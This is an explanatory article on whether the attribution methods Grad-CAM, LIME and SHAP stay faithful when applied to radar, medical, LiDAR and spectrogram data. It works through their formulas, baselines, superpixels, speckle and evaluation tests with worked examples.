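# Do Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP need adapting before they can be trusted on sensor data?

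## What do Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP compute, and what would make them trustworthy?

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are post-hoc explanation methods, which means they explain a trained model's output without changing the model. Each scores the parts of an input by how much they contributed to one output. The scores form an attribution map, which becomes a heatmap when drawn over an image. All three date from 2016 and 2017, and their usual settings for images come from work on photographs. Researchers now also apply them to radar images, medical scans, heart and brain recordings, sound and seismic waveforms. Whether the methods still work on these data without changes is an open question.

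Flood mapping is a typical case. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from microwave echoes collected along a flight path or orbit, so it works at night and through cloud. In *Explainable Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery*, Banerjee and Daou (2026) trained several neural networks to sort the pixels of satellite radar images into flooded land, permanent water and everything else. In a test scene of the 2016 monsoon flood in Assam, India, the Grad-CAM heatmap for a network called SegFormer-b2 follows the bends of the river. Banerjee and Daou take this as a sign that the network has picked out the features that matter for flooding. The heatmap for U-Net, an older design, is faint, and they say this explains its poor result, though they write in one passage that U-Net finds the main flooded channel and in another that it misses nearly the whole flood. In a second scene, the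 SegFormer heatmap is brightest at a river junction where the network wrongly predicts a large patch of flood, and they interpret the brightness as the cause of the mistake.

Both readings may be right, but a heatmap that simply highlighted wherever the network predicts flood, regardless of what the prediction is based on, would look the same in both scenes. That concern applies to photographs too. Radar adds another, because many explanation methods cover part of the image with grey or black. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) points out that such replacement values can have physical meaning in radar. For example, calm water appears dark, so a blacked-out patch can look like water. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) raises the more general concern that most explanation methods, and most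 metrics for evaluating them, come from work on natural images and may not suit remote sensing.

### Methods that remove parts of the input

Occlusion is the easiest method to picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether the network used the object itself or its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the dog's ball stayed in view the top label became "tennis ball". In symbols, let $f_c(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$ on input $x$, and let $x_{\Omega\leftarrow\alpha}$ be the same input with the region $\Omega$ filled by the value $\alpha$. The effect of covering the region is

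$$\Delta_c(\Omega) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\Omega\leftarrow\alpha}),$$

and a pixel's attribution is the average of $\Delta_c$ over all the squares that covered it. A deliberate change of this kind is a perturbation. The fill value $\alpha$ is the baseline, the reference value that stands for "this feature is absent".

Occlusion covers one region at a time, so it can miss regions that back each other up: if either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, covering one changes nothing. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many regions at once. It first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining, similar pixels that each count as one feature. It then makes a set of altered images, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels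 stayed on in the altered image $z$. Finally LIME fits a linear formula $g(z') = w\cdot z'$ to the model's scores by minimising

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

with a cap on the number of non-zero weights. $D$ is the distance between the altered image and the original, so images with little greyed out count most, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the rest lose influence. The weights $w$ are the explanation.

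Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of this approach. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image, no short linear formula will match it, though the error of the fit gives some warning. LIME's on-and-off patches also can't represent some kinds of behaviour, such as that of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" based on the tone of the whole picture.

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

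$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, or how much the output changes when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. Weighting by the fractions averages this change over every order in which the features could be added.

An invented flood model uses two features, radar echo strength and ground height. The place in question has a weak echo and lies a little above sea level. The table gives the model's flood probability for each set of features, under two ways of filling in a missing height.

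| Features present | Missing height = regional average | Missing height = 0 (sea level) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| echo only | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| height only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the regional average as baseline, the echo adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. Height adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. With zero as baseline, the echo gets 0.60 and height gets −0.05. The model and the place are the same, but height changes from strong evidence for flooding to weak evidence against it. Both results are arithmetically correct. They differ because the baseline determines what the ground is compared with, and this ground is low for the region but high relative to the sea.

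Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it offers no help in choosing a baseline. Their own definition of $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that share the features in $S$. Because this is hard to compute, they allow shortcuts, such as drawing the missing features from the data as if they were independent of the others, or filling in average values. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent. There is also the matter of cost, since $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets. For images, practitioners therefore fall back on superpixels and on an approximation called Kernel SHAP, which runs LIME's regression with a different weighting. A sample with $s$ of the $M$ features switched on gets the weight

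$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

which favours nearly empty images as well as nearly full ones. Those nearly empty images consist almost entirely of baseline.

### Methods that follow gradients

Grad-CAM removes nothing. It uses the inside of a convolutional network, a model that passes an image through layers of learned filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording where in the image the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. For each cell they compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$, meaning how much the score would shift if the value in that cell changed slightly. They average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map to get one weight per map, add up the weighted maps, and set negative totals to zero (the operation known as ReLU):

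$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software then stretches over the image. It needs no baseline, but the user must choose a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers separated classes less well.

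Gradients with respect to the input itself have a known blind spot. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got round this with integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient of the model $F$ along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

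$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Integrated Gradients scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the network's output for the input $x$ and its output for a baseline $x'$. This property is called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommended a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because black signifies the absence of objects, and also used one for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives a black image as its example of an uninformative input.

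Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns it the full change of 1. A Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time. The output changes only when the second feature is switched, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective, which seems right. They also argued that symmetry singles out the straight line among all possible paths, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and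 it provides other sets of axioms that uniquely characterize integrated gradients.

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all depend on a baseline. Grad-CAM does not, but testing it by deleting pixels requires one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misstates the model's reasoning. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by eye, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Remote sensing studies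 have still mostly relied on visual inspection. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 papers in which only 16 used quantitative metrics.

Two tests are meant to do better. *RISE* (2018) proposed the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their attributed importance and records the class probability. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in the explanation's favour. The randomisation test of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, all together or layer by layer, and checks whether the attribution maps change. Neither test is decisive. Deleting pixels creates an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the class probability may fall for that reason alone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the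 data and the task.

The flood study's scores are hard to interpret. On the deletion test, SegFormer-b2 did better, with an area of 0.048 against 0.057 for U-Net. On the "pointing game", which tests whether the brightest pixel of the heatmap falls inside the true flood, U-Net did better, succeeding on 20 of 27 images (0.74) against 18 (0.67). Banerjee and Daou conclude that SegFormer-b2's explanations are more faithful and U-Net's more precise. But the pointing game compares a heatmap with human labels, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it measures plausibility. The difference in deletion scores may also have a cause other than the heatmaps. U-Net keeps some confidence in flooding even on a blank image, and if deletion ends in the same blank image, that confidence enlarges U-Net's area however good the heatmap is.

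The original evidence for Grad-CAM on photographs was also modest. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, which is weak but higher than the rival methods' 0.168 to 0.220.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore misrepresent it on some input. They suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

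### What the explanation is for

How trustworthy an explanation must be depends on its use. A developer debugging a model needs a good lead, and can then check it by seeing whether the fix improves the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from the heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses but the same number of images, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. If the heatmaps had misled them, retraining would probably not have helped as much, and they would have lost some time.

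Scientific inference requires much more. A seismologist who concludes from a heatmap that one part of a waveform distinguishes earthquakes from explosions needs the map to be faithful to the model, and the model to have learned something true of the world. A faithful map shows spurious rules as well as real ones. When Sundararajan and colleagues used attributions to extract rules from a network that classifies questions, they found the sensible rule that "total number" signals a numerical answer, but also that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The seismologist's inference therefore needs support from outside the model, such as fresh data or an independent measurement.

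An explanation does not strictly need to be faithful to the model to warn users of errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, though every explanation would be false. The relevant evidence is how often the maps flag mistakes on cases with known answers, compared with simpler alarms. In the flood study, a heatmap would have to add to what the entropy of the predicted probabilities already provides. This entropy, which measures how undecided the output is, correlated with pixel errors at 0.44 for U-Net and 0.46 for SegFormer-b2.

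Plausibility helps most when the goal is to reassure a user, which also makes reassurance the riskiest use of an explanation. Evidence for this use has to come from experiments on people, and these must include wrong predictions to test whether trust falls when it should. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers to compare two networks by their heatmaps, and the workers tended to favour the more accurate one. However, the study used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it cannot show whether heatmaps help people catch errors.

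### Degrees of adaptation

Adaptation here means changing an explanation method or its tests to suit how a sensor records the world. The lightest kind changes a setting, such as filling an occluded patch of a radar image with the average value of dry land instead of the default black. Schlegel and Hänsch vary this setting in their flood study. They also replace square patches with superpixels that follow the shape of a river, which is a deeper change because it alters the features being explained. The difference matters for the sepia photograph, where no fill colour would help LIME but a feature for overall tone would.

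The most drastic option is to design a new method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods derived from Grad-CAM. Layer-CAM, for example, gives every position in a feature map its own weight instead of averaging the gradients. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the input with each feature map in turn and measures how much the class score changes relative to a baseline input, so the user has to choose a baseline, which Grad-CAM doesn't require.

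The more an adaptation changes a method, the more evidence it needs. SHAP's theorem about dividing the payoff still holds when the baseline changes, but a new heatmap formula needs new evidence that its maps depend on what the model learned.

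## Which assumptions about photographs do the methods carry, and which sensors break them?

How much a method needs to change depends on which of its steps rely on the input being a photograph. Six assumptions account for most of the problems. Some are built into the formulas, while others come from default settings that a user can replace.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Data that break it | Can a user change it? |
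|---|---|---|---|
| An object stands out from a background | Covering a region and expecting the score to fall | Land cover, which fills the whole scene | Only by covering many regions at once |
| Similar neighbouring pixels form a meaningful part | Superpixels in LIME and SHAP | Radar images with speckle | Yes |
| Noise adds to the signal | Fixed scales for comparing pixels | Radar, where speckle multiplies the signal | Yes |
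| Channels are colours | One on-off switch, or one map, for all channels | Spectral bands, polarisations, phase | Yes, except in Grad-CAM |
| Both axes are space | Compact patches; a coarse map stretched over the input | Spectrograms and, in part, radar | Yes for patches; Grad-CAM inherits the network's axes |
| A person can judge the map by eye | Visual inspection of heatmaps | Radar above all | Yes, by testing instead |

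### What a radar image records

Radar images fit all of these assumptions poorly because of how they are formed. A radar satellite sends microwave pulses down to one side of its path and records the strength and delay of the echoes. The strength, or backscatter, depends mainly on how rough the surface is and how well it conducts electricity, according to NASA's *Get to Know SAR*. Calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, but water roughened by wind can look bright. Buildings often act as corner reflectors, which send the pulse straight back and appear as bright spots.

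The Alaska Satellite Facility describes radar shadow as the area behind a steep slope or vertical feature that the beam can't reach. Shadow looks black, as a lake can, so a dark pixel may show a lake or an area that returned no echo.

Radar images also show the tops of tall objects in the wrong place. The radar positions each echo by its delay, and the top of a tower is closer to the satellite than its foot, so the top appears shifted towards the satellite and overlaps the ground in front. This effect is called layover. If the beam arrives at 35° from the vertical, the top of a 100-metre tower shifts by 100/tan 35°, or about 143 metres, which is about 14 pixels in an image with 10-metre pixels.

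Speckle, the grainy variation in radar images, arises because each pixel combines echoes from many reflectors too close together for the radar to separate. The echoes reinforce or cancel one another, so brightness varies widely even across a uniform field. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* points out that, unlike ordinary random noise, the same speckle pattern returns if the satellite repeats the recording under identical conditions.

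### Scenes without a background

Occlusion works well on a photograph of a dog because the rest of the picture can't replace the dog's face. A field of crops has no such part. When Klotz and colleagues covered a rectangle of farmland with black, the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image covered, the score was still 0.38. Redundancy explains some of this, since plenty of farmland remained visible after the first rectangle was covered, and the black fill may also have contributed. The image was an ordinary colour picture taken from above, so the assumption that an image has an irreplaceable part failed mainly because of the subject, not the sensor.

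Redundancy can leave LIME's regression with almost nothing to fit. Suppose a network outputs "farmland" whenever at least 3 of 15 superpixels remain visible, and LIME switches each one off with probability one half. Only 121 of the 32,768 possible combinations leave fewer than three visible, so a run of 1,000 altered images will include about four in which the output changes. Those four are also among the furthest from the original, so LIME's distance weighting counts them least. Klotz and colleagues, who also used 15 superpixels, describe LIME as giving nearly equal importance to all of them.

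Klotz and colleagues regard these near-equal weights as a failure to pick out the discriminative features, but whether they are one depends on the network. If any three patches of field are enough for its prediction, all the patches deserve equal credit, and exact Shapley values would give each of them one fifteenth of the total. The greater danger is in ranking the patches, because chance decides which comes first when the weights are nearly equal, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum then shows that patch as a hot spot.

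Radar pictures of single vehicles look more like photographs, with one object in the middle, but even there the background can hold evidence. *IRASNet*, a 2024 paper on recognising vehicles in radar images, divided SHAP values among the target, its shadow and the surrounding clutter. The shadow accounted for between 27% and 38% of the total, depending on the model. A shadow's outline carries information about the height and shape of whatever cast it, so a heatmap that highlights a tank's shadow may be correct.

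### When Grad-CAM merges regions

Scenes without a background often contain several separate regions of one class, such as two fields on either side of a road. Klotz and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM handles these badly because it averages the gradients over each feature map. A small example shows how. Take a 14 by 14 grid, so $Z=196$, and one feature map that equals 1 in two regions of 49 cells each and 0 elsewhere. Let the gradient of the class score be +3 throughout the left region, −1 throughout the right region and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM's weight for the map is

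$$\alpha=\frac{49\times 3+49\times(-1)}{196}=0.5,$$

and the heatmap is 0.5 in both regions. A stronger response in the right region would lower the score, yet the heatmap shows that region as support, just as strong as the left.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a remedy. Their variant multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell and only then adds up the maps:

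$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The left region now scores +3 and the right region −1.

Klotz and colleagues also cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one. Averaging doesn't readily explain this, because a single weight can't brighten one airplane and hide the other four if the feature map responds equally to all five. Either the map's responses differed between airplanes, or different maps responded to different airplanes.

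The argument has a further limit, which lies at the end of the network. Many networks reduce each feature map to its average, a step called global average pooling, and feed the averages into a linear formula:

$$y^c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

In a network that ends with global average pooling and a single linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging it loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of such networks, which they say include ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. Klotz and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of ResNets in their own experiments. If those ResNets had this standard ending, the mechanism in Klotz and colleagues' derivation can't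 explain Grad-CAM's results there.

Draelos and Carin had to use versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step to compare the two methods on photographs. For all 20 object classes, Grad-CAM then highlighted locations that differed from those the network used. They also show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. So the failure comes from the algorithm, but whether it appears depends on the network and the chosen layer. Grad-CAM can still fail at earlier layers and in networks that end with several fully connected layers. The proof also doesn't cover networks that label every pixel, such as the U-Net in the flood study.

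### When a fixed total spreads thin

SHAP and integrated gradients divide a fixed total among the features. So does layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and shares it out at each layer without loss. Consider an image of 120 by 120 pixels, 90% farmland and 10% town, for which a network gives both labels a score of 0.9. If the relevance for each label stays within its own area and the scores sum to 0.9, the averages per pixel are

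$$\frac{0.9}{12{,}960}\approx 0.00007\ \text{(farmland)},\qquad \frac{0.9}{1{,}440}\approx 0.00063\ \text{(town)}.$$

The town's pixels appear nine times as important, although the network is equally sure of both labels. Klotz and colleagues found a similar gap in LRP maps of a real scene, where pixel values peaked at 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for urban land, though peak values depend on more than area.

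Neither map is wrong on its own, but comparing them can mislead. On a shared colour scale, the farmland is nearly invisible. If the software instead scales each map to its own maximum, the difference between the maps disappears, and a single extreme pixel can dim the rest of its map. No setting removes the fixed total, because it is part of how these methods are defined. But adding up the scores within each region before comparing them gives 0.9 for both.

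### Superpixels, speckle and logarithms

LIME's formula accepts any division of the image into patches. Its default, as *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes, is an algorithm called Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position. A common alternative, SLIC, does the same with an explicit distance. In the notation of *Exploring and Exploiting Diversity for Image Segmentation* (2017), $d_c$ is the colour difference between two pixels, $d_s$ their distance in the image, $S$ the intended width of a superpixel and $m$ a constant that balances the two:

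$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}.$$

The same $m$ applies everywhere, which suits noise of roughly the same size everywhere. Speckle grows with the signal. Deledalle, Denis and colleagues (2017), in *MuLoG, or How to apply Gaussian denoisers to multi-channel SAR speckle reduction?*, give the usual model. The measured intensity $I$ is the surface's true reflectivity $R$ times a random speckle factor $s$ with an average of 1:

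$$I=R\,s,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[I]=\frac{R^2}{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of looks, meaning the separate measurements averaged into each pixel. With four looks, a bright field of reflectivity 100 has a standard deviation of 50, and two of its pixels typically differ by about 71. Two dark fields with reflectivities of 10 and 20 differ on average by only 10. SLIC's distance is therefore larger between two pixels in the bright field than between the two dark fields, so SLIC will tend to split the bright field and merge the dark ones.

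Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log I=\log R+\log s.$$

The variation in $\log s$ no longer depends on $R$. With four looks its standard deviation is 0.53, so two pixels of the same field typically differ by 0.75, whether the field is bright or dark. The difference across the boundary between the dark fields is now $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the speckle is still as large as the boundary. Averaging blocks of nine pixels would cut the typical difference to about 0.25 if their speckle were independent. *Robust Unsupervised Small Area Change Detection from SAR Imagery Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a procedure that takes the logarithm of the ratio between two radar images and smooths the speckle before forming superpixels.

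The average of $\log s$ is below zero, about −0.58 for a single look, so averaging the logarithms over a uniform field and converting back gives only 56% of the true reflectivity unless the user adds a correction, as Deledalle and colleagues do. A fill-in value computed without this correction would be too dark.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *C-RISE*, attribute the poor performance of optical explanation methods on radar to multiplicative noise. Taking a logarithm would make that noise additive, but the figures above suggest this would solve only part of the problem. The assumption that noise is additive enters through the distance measure used to group pixels into patches and through tests that add artificial noise to an input, not through the formulas of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which contain no noise term.

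*Meaningful Objects Segmentation from SAR Images* (2015) reports that speckle often spoils segmentation by producing small isolated regions. In the comparisons in *Fuzzy SLIC* (2018), superpixel algorithms hardly differed on clean images but performed differently under multiplicative noise, so the choice of algorithm matters more for radar than for photographs. Both studies measured the patches rather than the explanations, so they only give reason to suspect that the explanations are bad. *LIMEcraft* (2021) says that noise produces patches of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks as relevant. As a remedy, it lets users draw the patches themselves.

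The clearest measurements come from scanned documents, which also lack natural objects. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on the same pages and measured how well the rankings of regions agreed. The rank correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, 0.93 with boxes that character-recognition software drew around the text, and 0.98 with a grid of 4 by 4 squares.

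The plain grid's lead over superpixels probably comes from the number of regions, since its regions match the layout of a page no better than superpixels do. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the text boxes scored 0.03, while the plain grid scored 0.13, worse than either superpixel method. The regions that gave the most stable explanations were therefore not the ones that gave the most faithful explanations. The text boxes also revealed that the network was using identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that superpixels often hid.

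### Channels that are not colours

The red, green and blue channels of a photograph usually work together, so software treats them as one feature. LIME switches off all the channels of a superpixel at once. Other methods score each channel separately, and users add the scores, as Klotz and colleagues did for satellite images with up to ten spectral bands. If a pixel's near-infrared value contributes +0.4 to "forest" and its red value contributes −0.4, the sum is zero, and the pixel looks the same as one the network ignored.

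Radar channels can differ even more in meaning. A radar can send and receive waves with vertical (V) or horizontal (H) polarisation, which is the direction in which the wave oscillates. According to NASA, the VV channel responds most to rough surfaces such as bare soil, VH to the leaves and branches of a forest canopy, and HH to double bounces off buildings, tree trunks or flooded vegetation. A user of a network that detects flooded forest would want to know whether it relied on the HH channel, but a single switch for all channels can't show this.

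Recordings from many instruments at once raise the same difficulty. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) adapts a method that hides random parts of a photograph to hide different stretches of time in different channels. One of its data sets has 144 channels. This kind of change keeps the arithmetic the same but multiplies the number of features, which multiplies the number of model runs needed for a stable result.

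Phase is harder to handle. A radar pixel is a complex number, with an amplitude and a phase that records where in its cycle the returning wave was. Phase is an angle, so 359° and 1° are almost the same, yet their ordinary average is 180°. Deledalle and colleagues explain that the phase difference between two recordings can reveal the height of the ground. Correlations between polarisations carry information that no single channel contains. If two channels matter only in combination, Shapley values give each of them half the credit, so the resulting map looks the same as one for two channels that contributed separately.

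LIME, SHAP and occlusion can all turn each input channel on or off separately. Grad-CAM can't, because the network usually mixes the channels in its first layer and Grad-CAM works near the last. Some evidence can't be shown on any map of pixels. For example, *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Datcu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) includes the imaging geometry and the image's frequency spectrum among the cues needed to understand a radar scene.

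### Axes that are not both space

A dog is still a dog wherever it appears in a photograph, but moving a whistle up the frequency axis of a spectrogram, which plots frequency against time, turns it into a higher note. LIME's superpixels also join only adjacent cells. A musical note has energy at several separate frequencies at once, so LIME will treat it as several features.

Default settings can still produce useful explanations. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) applied LIME to spectrograms of the stray radio emissions that electronic devices give off. Quickshift divided each spectrogram into about 200 patches with no particular physical meaning, yet the explanations showed that the network was using the background instead of the signal. A developer can act on that finding, but an engineer who wants to know which frequency identifies a device needs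 features that follow the frequency axis.

Radar images have two spatial axes, but one records distance from the satellite, so layover distorts it. A faithful heatmap would place evidence from the top of the 100-metre tower 14 pixels away from the tower's position on a street map. Anyone checking the heatmap against a building map would count this as an error. A single bright pixel may also combine echoes from the tower and the street, which pixel attribution cannot separate.

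### Judging a map by eye

People are unreliable judges of heatmaps even on photographs. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, and asked which was more focused on the named object. The workers chose Grad-CAM more often for most classes, including sofas, where it won by 80% to 13%. Yet for this network HiResCAM provably showed the locations behind the score, while Grad-CAM did not. A network may recognise a boat by the water around it, in which case a faithful map would highlight the water.

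On a photograph, a viewer can at least see that the highlighted area is water. Radar images are harder to interpret, because a vehicle appears as scattered points and lines that change with the viewing angle. In *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small network that identified 93.8% of the test images in a standard collection of military vehicles. For a correctly identified T-72 tank, the Grad-CAM heatmap covered part of the background as well as the tank. Guo and colleagues conclude that judging whether this was reasonable requires an analysis of the radar physics. The highlighted background might be the tank's shadow, or clutter that happened to differ between vehicles in the training images. Shadow falls on the side away from the radar, so an analyst who knows the viewing direction can begin to tell them apart.

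## What can stand in for a missing measurement?

A convolutional network needs a number in every pixel, so an explanation method usually has to replace a measurement with a baseline value instead of removing it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline has to be a value the input could take, which makes a placeholder for "missing" indistinguishable to the network from a real reading of the same value. In sensor data, that reading often has a specific physical meaning.

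### Why zero is rarely neutral

CT scans measure density in Hounsfield units. *A Review on the Use of Imaging Biomarkers in Oncology Clinical Trials* explains that distilled water is 0 on this scale and air is −1000. A lung is mostly air, so a patch filled with zeros appears as dense as water, and a network trained to find fluid or tumours may classify it as disease. The same review describes guidelines that use a threshold of 10 units when judging whether a mass in the adrenal gland may be malignant. Filling a mass of 30 units with zeros moves it below that threshold.

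Software usually rescales the data before they reach the network, which changes what zero means. If it subtracts the average of the training data, zero becomes the average reading. If it clips a CT scan to the range from −1000 to 400 and rescales that range to 0 to 1, zero becomes air. Radar intensities come in either linear units or decibels, so filling a gap with the default value of zero can make it look like very calm water in linear units, where zero means no echo, or like a building in decibels, where zero means a strong echo.

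Some instruments never record zero. Klotz and colleagues point out that a zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning and that near-infrared bands always pick up some radiation. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that resting brain activity is rarely flat at zero, and samples its baselines from the data set rather than using zero.

The 2017 paper calls zero a reasonable, although arbitrary, choice because an input of all zeros gives every class a score of exactly zero if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions pass through the origin. In practice, the scores are often close to zero even with bias terms. This argument doesn't cover occlusion and LIME, which fill only part of the input, so the zeros form a patch that contrasts with the values around it.

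Integrated gradients also gives no credit to a reading equal to the baseline, however much the network depends on it, because its formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that using a zero baseline means confusing a reading's importance to the model with its difference from zero. This does most harm when a low reading is the finding. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure along the gullet. Disease can show up as the absence of normal pressure waves, and a zero baseline suppresses the credit for the region where the waves are missing.

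### Measurements that can really be absent

LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, avoids part of the problem because it produces a point cloud, a list of the positions where a pulse hit something. An explanation method can delete points from the list without replacing them. To explain networks that detect objects such as cars, *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) runs the networks on random subsets of the points. A point's score is the average quality of the detection over the runs that kept that point.

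The procedure still had to suit the sensor. Schinagl and colleagues divide space into small cubes and remove all the points in a cube together, much as neighbouring points go missing together in real recordings when one object partly hides another. They rotate and shift the cubes at random between runs so that the final map can distinguish single points. They also remove fewer cubes at long range, because a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as a car 50 metres away. If they used the same removal rate at every distance, the network might find every near car and miss every distant one, and neither result would show which points mattered.

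Deleting points isn't perfectly realistic either, because it leaves a gap with nothing in front of it, whereas an object that blocks the laser returns points of its own. Deletion also requires a network that accepts any number of points. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021), which explains a diagnosis based on the shape of the hippocampus, a structure in the brain, replaces points instead of deleting them. Setting a point's coordinates to zero would only move it to the origin, so the method swaps it for a matching point on a hull that encloses the hippocampus shapes of all the patients.

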